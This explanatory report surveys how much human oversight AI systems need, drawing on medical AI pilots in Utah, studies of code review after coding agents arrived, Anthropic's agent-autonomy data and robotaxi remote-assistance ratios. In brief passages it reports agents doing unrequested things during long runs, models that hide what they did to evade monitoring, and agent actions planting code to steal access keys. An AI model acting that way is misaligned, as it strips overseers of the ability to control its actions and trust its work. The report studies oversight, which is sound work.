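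In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of those models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behaved the same way, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier, so about 7 points a year would remain. Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over, particularly because a cap would give developers more reason to improve models in other ways.

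Loss still has a practical advantage over benchmarks because it has remained a useful measure of progress while many of them have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Kaplan would keep loss but also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is especially relevant to oversight costs, since two models with the same overall score could need very different amounts of attention if one were better at hiding what it did.

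### Oversight that depends on a track record

In Utah, a medical pilot ties the amount of review to the number of patients an AI system has treated. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year trial in which its AI issues initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

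Suppose the service treats 100 new patients a week and each review takes five minutes. Physicians spend a little over eight hours on reviews in the first week and in each of the next four. Switching to reviewing decisions afterwards shortens patients' waits but saves no physician time, and a patient may already be using the wrong cream when the physician notices. If physicians then review a sample of ten patients a week, the work drops to 50 minutes a week. The average review time per patient has fallen from five minutes to half a minute, although the model may not have changed.

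A longer clean record is stronger evidence of a low error rate, by the same arithmetic as for random samples. If reviewers catch every error, a system that gets 3 percent of cases wrong has only about a 5 percent chance of a clean record over 100 cases. A system that gets 0.6 percent wrong has about the same chance over 500 cases, so a clean record of that length is good evidence that the error rate is below 0.6 percent. If reviewers catch only 80 percent of errors, that limit rises to about 0.75 percent.

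Whether an error rate of 0.6 percent is low enough depends on what an error does. It might be acceptable for a cream that can irritate the skin but not for a drug that can cause internal bleeding. Showing that the rate was ten times lower would take about 5,000 cases without an error. A track record can justify less review, but regulators should ask for a longer one when errors could do more harm.

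An earlier Utah pilot involved riskier treatments. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and hypertension. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class and would then check about 10 percent at random. Counting each class separately makes sense because a good record with one kind of drug is weak evidence of how the AI will do with another. But with a 10 percent sample, the cost of review still grows with volume, since an increase from 1,000 renewals to 10,000 raises the number of checks from about 100 to about 1,000.

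Utah's Medical Licensing Board thought these safeguards were not enough. In a letter on 20 April 2026, it strongly recommended suspending the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). A rule for when review may decrease doesn't determine how much review patients need to begin with.

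Companies also have a financial reason to reduce review. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, two minutes of review cost $5, slightly more than the lowest monthly fee. The company could hardly afford to have physicians approve every prescription indefinitely at that price.

The Utah Department of Commerce's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), limits this pressure in two ways. Nolla may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for harm the AI causes, so it has more reason to prevent errors than a firm that can pass the cost to its customers. It must also follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and it can change the proposal only with the state's written consent.

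Even if a new model scored higher on every medical benchmark, the old model's record would be little help in predicting its mistakes. A cautious regulator would therefore restart the count at each major update. At 100 patients a week, a company that replaced its model every five weeks would then never get past the stages in which physicians review every case.

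## What happened to code review as coding tools became more capable?

Software teams have changed models many times since 2022, whereas a medical pilot may run for a year on one model. The platforms that software teams use also record when each review began and ended, so researchers can look for a link between how long reviews take and how capable the tools are.

To change a product, a developer edits a copy of its code and opens a pull request. Automated tests usually run first. A colleague then reads the changed lines, comments on them, and either approves the change or asks for revisions, which the developer makes and the colleague checks. After approval, someone merges the change into the shared code, and a later release delivers it to customers.

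The time from opening a pull request to approving it is easy to measure, but it overstates the time spent on oversight because it includes waiting. A pull request may wait two days for a ten-minute review. Comments and revision requests reflect effort more closely, though a careful reviewer can read for an hour and approve without commenting.

### Evidence from hundreds of firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied what happened when companies adopted AI coding tools. They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data combine code activity, calendars, AI use and tasks in the project tracker Jira. Jellyfish read the manuscript only to check that it disclosed nothing proprietary.

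The two Harvard economists keep revising the paper. The version of 4 August 2026 covers 718 firms up to March 2026. A revision of 14 November covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August 2026, according to a software author's account of the results, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). The estimates differ enough between the two versions that it matters which one a figure comes from.

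Both versions use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted the tools at different times. Suppose one firm adopts coding agents in March and another waits until September. In February, the average review takes 20 hours at both. By August, it takes 32 hours at the first firm and 23 at the second. The estimated effect is 9 hours, because the first firm's reviews would presumably have slowed by 3 hours anyway. This works only if review times at the two firms would otherwise have changed in the same way. Chen and Stratton find that plausible because the timing of adoption depends on how long each firm takes to complete security checks, legal approval and small pilots. But a firm that rewrote its review rules in the month it bought the agents would still distort the result.

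Woodruff gives these November estimates of what changes after a firm adopts agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review, once a reviewer has started | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
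| Jira issues resolved | +13.7% (borderline significance) |

Review labour rose by almost exactly the same percentage as the number of lines of code. Review labour per pull request rose by about 6 percent. A Jira issue is a unit of planned work that counts as resolved once its code is in use. Review labour per resolved issue rose by about 26 percent, or by 43 percent if the borderline rise in issues was due to chance. These ratios are rough because each estimate has its own margin of error. They suggest that total review labour grew mainly because there was more code to read, and that each finished piece of work also took noticeably more labour to review.

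The delays make the growth in labour look larger than it was. Active reviews lasted 58.5 percent longer, and there were 35.7 percent more pull requests. Total labour would have more than doubled if reviewers had spent the same share of each active review working on it as before, but they probably now spend more of that time waiting for the author or dealing with other changes.

Total human labour may have fallen. At these rates, an engineer who used to spend 30 hours a week writing code and 6 reviewing it would now spend about 23 hours writing and 8 to 9 reviewing. Oversight takes up more of the week, but the two jobs together take four hours less.

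In the August version, with older AI assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types or answer questions in a chat, lines of code rose by 12 percent, commits (saved sets of changes) by 9 percent and pull requests by 5 percent. Only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised the same three measures by 30, 20 and 23 percent. Chen and Stratton attribute the review bottleneck to agents. Review times rose by 49 percent in the August version, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a report on a French site for developers.

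The August version found no significant rise in resolved issues after firms adopted agents, and ruled out a rise of more than 12 percent. The November version's estimate is above that limit, at 13.7 percent. It adds five months of data and covers fewer firms, so the higher estimate could be due to better agents, more practice with them, or the different sample.

The August data also showed no significant change in employment, and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total staff. If staffing stayed level in the later months too, the additional review came mostly out of existing engineers' time. Hiring would not add reviewers quickly in any case, since people who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of reviews in the November data. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), one junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that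 only one senior colleague could approve changes on their project, and looked at the junior's work about once a week.

By November, 79.1 percent of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Each developer was producing more code, so the number of reported bugs per line probably fell, as it should with careful review. But Woodruff points out that the paper has no data on outages, and that firms which pay to analyse their engineering may be more disciplined than most.

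Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4 percent. Woodruff worries about how executives will respond to the second figure. A company can shorten the time to approval by making smaller changes and writing better tests, but also by approving more changes without reading them.

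### A company that read less of its code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests each of them merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then its total number of pull requests was 3.1 times the early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

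The company coped mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent, but about half of all pull requests still got a human approval with no comment.

Because volume had tripled, people still reviewed more changes than before. These shares, applied to that growth, imply that the number of pull requests with some human review rose about 2.4-fold, and the number with a written human comment about 1.7-fold. In the equation H = F + sum of (n × s × t), n tripled and s fell by about a quarter. He and colleagues had no record of t, the minutes people spent on each check. Total hours would have stayed level only if the average human review had become about 58 percent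 shorter. That is possible, because the median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled, and a silent approval can follow a careful reading or a glance.

Delays were a misleading guide to effort at this company too. At the worst point in 2025, one pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. That figure then fell because more changes were merged without a person reviewing and commenting on them. Among changes that did get this kind of review, the figure was 63 hours before the surge, peaked at about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

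Faros AI's 2026 data show a median review time 441.5 percent longer and 31.3 percent more merges with no review, according to *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026). Faros sells engineering analytics, as Osmani notes, so it benefits when managers worry about their review queues. The increase in review time can't be mainly reading time. If each review took 5.4 times as many hours of attention, someone who used to review for five hours a week would need 27, even with no more pull requests to read. The increase in unreviewed merges may partly reflect a larger total number of merges.

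An earlier Faros analysis, from June 2025, covered more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. According to Dubach's essay on AI and productivity, teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, and their pull requests were 154 percent larger and took 91 percent longer to review. Teams that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways, so these differences are weaker evidence than before-and-after comparisons of the same firms or developers.

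The Faros results are compatible with Chen and Stratton's, because a team with too much code to review can delay some changes and approve others with little scrutiny. Woodruff had expected most teams to approve changes with little scrutiny, but changed his mind after reading that review labour had risen across 655 firms. The company in He and colleagues' study did both, but it had an unusually strong reason to keep merging because merged pull requests were its official measure of success.

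### Why did reviews slow down?

More pull requests can lengthen delays considerably even if each one needs no more attention. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue,

average time to get through = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

If a team can review 100 pull requests a week and receives 50, a 35.7 percent increase brings arrivals to about 68 and cuts spare capacity from 50 to 32. The average time to get through the queue then rises by about 56 percent, which matches the November estimate for approval time. A team that started busier would see a larger increase, so the match shows only that volume could account for the delay.

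The larger volume of code is a poor explanation for the 38.6 percent rise in comments per change, because overloaded reviewers would normally write fewer. Chen and Stratton suspect that the drafts are worse, and in their model AI can affect both the quantity and quality of the code that reaches reviewers. In the August version of their paper, a larger share of changes needed revision. Pipeline Mag, in an article it labels as AI-generated, reports that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed flat. The paper's own figures are consistent with little change in size, since 30 percent more lines across 23 percent more pull requests makes each one only about 6 percent longer.

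He and colleagues found less evidence of poor drafts. They compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the merge and received about 9 percent more human comments, but they did not go through more rounds of revision, as bad drafts should have. Reviewers may instead have needed longer to understand code that the submitter had not written and could not explain as well. However, AI use was not randomly assigned, and developers may have given AI the harder tasks or the safer ones.

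Comment counts also need careful interpretation, because automated reviewers wrote about half of all review comments at He and colleagues' company. The researchers had to remove those comments to see what human reviewers were doing.

Reviewers at some companies now have larger changes to read. The median pull request at He and colleagues' company grew from 35 to 61 lines. At Meta, significant lines per change rose by 106 percent in a year and changes per developer by 51 percent, according to DX, another company that sells engineering analytics. Together, those increases mean about three times as many lines per developer. DX adds that reviewers now get to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours. But size can't explain the 20 percent delay that He and colleagues measured, because they had adjusted for it.

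Stricter rules could also slow reviews without any change in the code. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-written changes had caused outages, and that the company then required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. If many firms tightened their rules soon after adopting agents, the resulting delays would appear in the study as an effect of the agents. The evidence for this is one account from 21 interviews, and He and colleagues' company instead introduced automatic approval for some changes.

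Volume therefore accounts for most of the growth in total review labour, and probably for much of the waiting. The extra comments on each change point to faults in AI-written code or to reviewers' unfamiliarity with it.

### Three generations of tools

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares successive kinds of AI coding tool using data on more than 100,000 developers. The data combine public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub with confidential usage records from its owner, Microsoft. The first kind of tool, autocomplete, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take on a task and return a finished pull request.

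The three economists matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because a control group from the same year would have included people privately using AI. The table gives the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A repository is the store of code for one project. The last column counts only work that the agents produced themselves.

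| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |

Together, the three tools multiply lines of code by about 17 but releases by only 1.3. Some of this gap may arise because agents write longer code than people do for the same job. But the gap also appears with autocomplete, where a developer accepts or rejects every suggestion.

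Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as review, coordination and design. From the autocomplete results, they estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is about 0.25. This measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value below 1 means that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and effort at the next stage stays the same, their estimates imply that

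growth factor at the next stage = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Under this formula, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 43 percent. A tenfold increase raises it by 59 percent, which is the maximum. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive because it assumes that every stage works in the same way. Agents did better than the formula implies at several stages, partly because they can produce whole pull requests themselves.

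The study does not measure hours of review, so the gap between code and releases can't be used to estimate the effort people spend on oversight. A developer may delay a release because a feature needs a better design or because nobody has asked for it. In the model, each unit of AI output requires 1 ÷ φ units of human review, where φ is higher when the output is easier to check. Greater AI capability could reduce the review needed per unit by raising φ. If a better AI model tripled the amount of output and doubled φ, total review would grow by only half.

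None of this evidence isolates the effect of model capability, because each new generation of tools also changed how people worked. A developer using autocomplete checks every suggestion while writing, whereas one using an autonomous agent may not see the code until it is a finished pull request. Some checking that used to be part of writing code has therefore moved into review, so review labour can go up even if the total amount of checking stays the same. Chen and Stratton's comparison of assistants with agents has the same problem.

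Changes of model within a single tool are more informative. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The tool's effect on their commits was fairly stable while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, more than practice, made the effect grow, but the evidence for Opus 4.5 covers only about a month.

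He and colleagues got a different answer from another test. After each of three releases, including Opus 4.5, they checked whether developers who used AI gained more than those who did not. They found no clear additional gain, but a developer's output rose with the amount of AI-written code they had accumulated. This test was also weak, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and because it could not detect improvements that reached everyone at once, such as better automated reviewers.

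Even a clear jump after a release would not show whether ability or use caused it. Demirer and colleagues cite a study of the coding tool Cursor in which developers sent its agents 44 percent more messages per week after the late-2025 model releases, with most of the increase in complex tasks. People responded to better models by giving them more and harder work. To measure the effect of ability alone, researchers would have to give two models the same tasks, have the same reviewers check the results to the same standard, and time them. This would hold n and s in the equation constant and measure t. In the studies of firms and developers, all three change together, so the studies can show that the arrival of better tools raised the cost of review, but not what would have happened if companies had delegated the same amount of work.

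### What a change can break

Osmani argues that the right approach to review depends heavily on who is doing it. A solo developer whose product has no users yet may lose an afternoon to a bad change, while a team that maintains a decade-old application may break something that thousands of customers depend on.

He and colleagues found that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had risen 2.6-fold and new features 2.1-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. The additional work was therefore not mainly routine maintenance that needs little review. AI adoption raised output by about 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. If older code has more customers depending on it, most of the growth happened where mistakes do less harm, but a repository's age is a crude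 measure of the stakes.

Their comparison of review times adjusts for the size of a change but not for the damage it could do. The company's oversight gap may have barely widened if reviewers were skipping mostly harmless changes, but it may have widened a great deal if they were skipping whatever arrived on a busy day. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though such counts miss defects that take months to surface.

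They recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review. The choice of criterion greatly affects the cost. By the end of their study, AI was writing about 90 percent of the company's pull requests. A rule like the one that followed the outages, which required a senior engineer to approve everything an AI had written, would have covered nine in ten changes, including spelling corrections. Under a rule that covered only payments and logins, the number of reviews would have grown with the number of changes to those parts of the product, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

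## How closely do people supervise agents they have put to work?

People can wait until code review to check an agent's work if nothing takes effect until someone merges the change. But an agent that deletes files, sends emails or edits a live database can do damage while it is still working. To prevent that, people have to set limits in advance or supervise the agent during the job.

A user can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong, or leave it alone until it asks a question. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions over 40 minutes. Approving each one in six seconds takes ten minutes of attention, but the interruptions are so frequent that the user can do little else. Watching closely takes the full 40 minutes. Answering two questions at two minutes each takes four minutes, but this works only if the agent can tell when it needs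 help.

People therefore spend more time approving actions when an agent takes more of them, more time watching when it runs longer, and more time answering questions when it is unsure more often. A better model may reduce all three on a given job, but its user may respond by giving it longer jobs.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, using data from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but nearly all the work there was programming. The API, through which thousands of customers build Claude into their own products, covers a wider range of work. However, the researchers saw only separate tool calls there, each a single action such as running a command or sending a message, and could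 not reliably join them into sessions.

Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

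Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt. With experience, people let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and some newcomers may not have found the setting for automatic approval yet. People who distrust the tool are also less likely to reach 750 sessions.

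Automatic approval requires far fewer decisions from users. In a session of 20 turns with ten actions each, a user who approves each action manually makes 200 decisions and interrupts about once. A user with automatic approval approves no actions manually and interrupts about twice. But the logs record only when users acted, not whether they were reading along or had stepped away, so they can't show how much time automatic approval saved.

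Users also interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. So the rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 percent of turns doesn't mean that users caught nearly twice as many errors.

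These figures also predate auto mode becoming the default for many subscribers. A new user who keeps the default settings may now supervise the agent much as an experienced user did in January.

Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it offered the user a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases and asked for approval or confirmation before acting in 11 percent. Like marks on doubtful outputs, such questions can save the user attention. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An agent also won't ask when it is confident but wrong, so a user who relies only on its questions will miss those errors.

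### Do longer runs come from better models or more trust?

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

The length of the longest turns rose smoothly, even as new models came out. Anthropic argues that it would have jumped with each release if autonomy depended only on model capability. Growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed too. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. One possible reason is that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Another is that people returning from holiday may have swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work.

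The decline is better evidence than the smooth rise that use affects turn length. Users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden improvement in ability could produce a gradual rise in turn length. The decline is harder to explain by ability, because there is no reason to think the models got worse in January. But if a change in who was using the product could shorten the longest turns, such a change could also have lengthened them earlier.

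Turn length is an imperfect measure of a model's ability, because a better model may finish the same job sooner. Demirer and colleagues found a jump in commits after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, during a period when turn lengths were rising smoothly. Both results can be right if developers got more done with the new model without leaving it to work alone for much longer.

The main evidence that ability reduces supervision comes from Anthropic's own staff, who intervened 39 percent less often per session as Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude may have needed less correction because it made fewer mistakes, but staff may also have given it a larger share of easy tasks. The success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the number of interventions is averaged over all sessions. If a hard session takes eight interventions and an easy one takes two, the average drops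 from 5 to 3.2 when the share of hard sessions falls from a half to a fifth, even with the same model. Staff also had four months to learn to give better instructions. Comparing interventions within the hardest category would rule out a change in the mix of tasks, but not the effect of practice.

Anthropic concludes from the staff data and turn lengths that models have a significant "deployment overhang" of unused autonomy. It contrasts the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's 50 percent time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

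Anthropic acknowledges that the gap between 42 minutes and five hours doesn't measure the overhang, because a model might do five hours of human work in 40 minutes. METR's tests also have no real-world consequences, and few people would leave an agent alone on important work if it failed half the time. How much autonomy a model can handle depends on how much harm its failures would do, so the same model could have a large overhang on prototypes and none on a payment system.

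If the overhang is real, some current supervision is unnecessary, and people could lower its cost by changing their habits and settings, without any new model. But they could also cut supervision they still need, and turn lengths and approval rates would look the same in both cases.

### Do people supervise riskier work more closely?

On the public API, people were more involved in simple tasks than in complex ones. Some form of human involvement was present in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws.

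Anthropic gives two likely explanations for why people supervise complex tasks less closely. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence. Anthropic couldn't check the second explanation directly because it can't see how long an API user has worked with agents.

Human work can increase even when people check a lower share of actions. If a simple task takes 5 tool calls and a complex one takes 200, people are involved in about 4 calls on the simple task and 134 on the complex one. In the equation for total hours, the number of actions rises much faster than the checked share falls.

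Some of the difference may also come from the labels. Claude judged the complexity of each call and whether a person was involved. When the researchers checked its judgments by hand, it was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none, sometimes because the software was moderating or analysing a message that a person had written. The percentages are therefore upper bounds on human involvement. If such moderation mostly counts as simple work, the true gap between simple and complex tasks is smaller than 20 points.

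Complexity is different from risk, since a compiler written for fun can fail harmlessly while a one-line edit can take down a shop's checkout. To estimate risk, Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10, both for the harm an error could do and for how independently the agent was working. The researchers then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. These are some of the groups with especially high average risk or autonomy:

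| Kind of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that systems are running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The table is weak evidence that people supervise agents more closely when mistakes matter more, because it would look much the same if risk and autonomy were unrelated. The riskiest groups would then tend to have ordinary autonomy, and the most autonomous groups ordinary risk. Few groups scored high on both, but that could also happen by chance. If 5 percent of groups were high-risk and 30 percent were highly autonomous, only 1.5 percent would be both if the two were unrelated. One group that scored high on both, with 6.0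 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, involved planting hidden code to steal access keys, although Anthropic suspects that many such actions were security tests.

The autonomy score is also an imperfect measure of supervision, because an agent that follows explicit instructions gets a low score even if nobody watches it carry them out.

Overall, 80 percent of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of calls. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Light supervision is reasonable for most of an agent's work if almost all of it can be undone. But because these are separate averages, they don't measure how closely people supervise the actions with the highest stakes. The 27 percent of calls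 with no apparent human involvement could include every irreversible action or none of them.

At 30 seconds each, approving a million actions would take more than 8,300 hours, but approving only the 8,000 irreversible ones would take about 67. A company would still need a reliable way to identify them, and some reversible mistakes are expensive too. For example, an engineer can undo a faulty update to an online shop within an hour but can't recover the orders lost in that time.

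Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend concentrating human attention before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. They argue that when people stop watching each step, the work shifts to deciding beforehand what the agent may touch, and to validating the result and repairing any damage afterward. A fall in approvals may therefore overstate the fall in total oversight cost.

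Outsiders often have difficulty telling where those checks are. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. They found that 37 gave clear information about monitoring records, but only 6 did so about where checkpoints were placed, and only 2 about recovery from errors. The companies and researchers behind the other documents may have had checkpoints without describing them. Anthropic has a similar difficulty, because a customer's employees may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see.

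Its data also cover only one provider's models, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the API calls. The sample consists of individual calls, so a job with hundreds of file edits counts far more than one that sends a single payment. The figures therefore describe typical agent actions better than typical agent jobs, and they provide little information about rare, high-stakes jobs.

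### What makes developers look closely

Interviews can reveal what usage logs leave out, such as why someone decided to read an agent's work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents at least weekly, and 12 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Most of the people in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study hardly ever watched an agent live. They put their effort in before and after the agent ran. Some wrote standing instructions or lists of things the agent must never delete. They also drafted plans with the agent and split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. Dhanorkar and colleagues think live monitoring seemed unnecessary because the pieces were small, so the agents finished quickly and the results were easy to check. If so, people who hand over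 whole jobs may need to watch more or design checkpoints instead.

Watching was also of limited use because developers often couldn't fix a problem while the agent was running. One developer found that new directions didn't get an agent back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. That kind of supervision can limit the damage and save some waiting, but the developer still has to make a second attempt.

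The purpose of the code strongly influenced how closely developers checked it. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how it worked. Another sometimes checked agents' changes to existing products more strictly than changes made by a person. For a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration, a developer was happy to let the agent "run wild". The code's practical impact seems to explain this contrast better than the agent's ability does, since developers could use the same agent for both kinds of work.

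Developers also looked for signs of trouble. An unusually long run or conversation made some of them suspicious, and one had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, agents began doing things nobody had asked for. Developers used failed tests to decide which parts of the code to inspect. They often read less of the code when tests passed, which is sensible only if the tests cover the faults that matter.

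Developers were less able to check unfamiliar work, although safety would require them to check it more carefully. One developer who didn't know a software library usually had to trust the model's use of it. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". More capable agents let people take on work outside their expertise, where they are worse at checking the result. The hours spent on oversight may then stay the same or fall while the oversight gap widens.

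Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of these habits are. Most of the participants worked at well-funded companies, where the cost of running agents hardly affected their decisions. The participants were also using agents from mid-2025.

### How many vehicles can one person support?

Companies that operate driverless vehicles employ remote staff to help when a vehicle meets something it can't interpret, and the number of vehicles per person gives a rough measure of what live oversight costs. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote specialists can only advise a truck, for example about an unusual road closure. Tesla's remote staff can also drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office. A person who is driving one car can't help another at the same time, which limits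 how many vehicles each person can oversee.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, although some vehicles would have been parked or charging at any given time. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride.

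The ratio is possible because the assistants answer requests instead of watching the cars. When a car may need help getting around an obstacle, it sends a request to a pool of staff, and someone trained for that kind of request replies within seconds. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and can reject the advice. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. Waymo also writes that improvements to the driving system have reduced requests per mile, and that it will adjust staffing accordingly.

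This is more direct evidence than the Claude Code data that more capable systems need less supervision, because requests per mile adjust for the amount of work. Total requests can still rise if the fleet drives enough extra miles. Outsiders can't check the size of the improvement, however. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that it asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often their remote staff help, and all seven refused to say.

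In the *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) of Pony AI, a Chinese robotaxi company, chief executive James Peng said he was confident that one remote assistant would be able to monitor 30 vehicles by the end of that year. 虎嗅网's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the company has since moved from 20 vehicles per person to 30. A fleet of 1,000 would then need 34 people on duty instead of 50, but it would need 50 again once it grew to 1,500. The difference between Pony AI's 30 and Waymo's 43 doesn't show whose cars drive better, because monitoring vehicles may take more continuous attention than answering their requests.

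Governments can also set the ratio. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully autonomous taxis, or 334 officers for a fleet of 1,000. Pony AI's reported ratio is one-tenth of that, perhaps because the company and the ministry count different staff or because the rules have changed since the trial version. The guidelines also require a driver or safety officer on board every bus, even a fully autonomous one. A bus can therefore need much more human time than a taxi that drives equally well.

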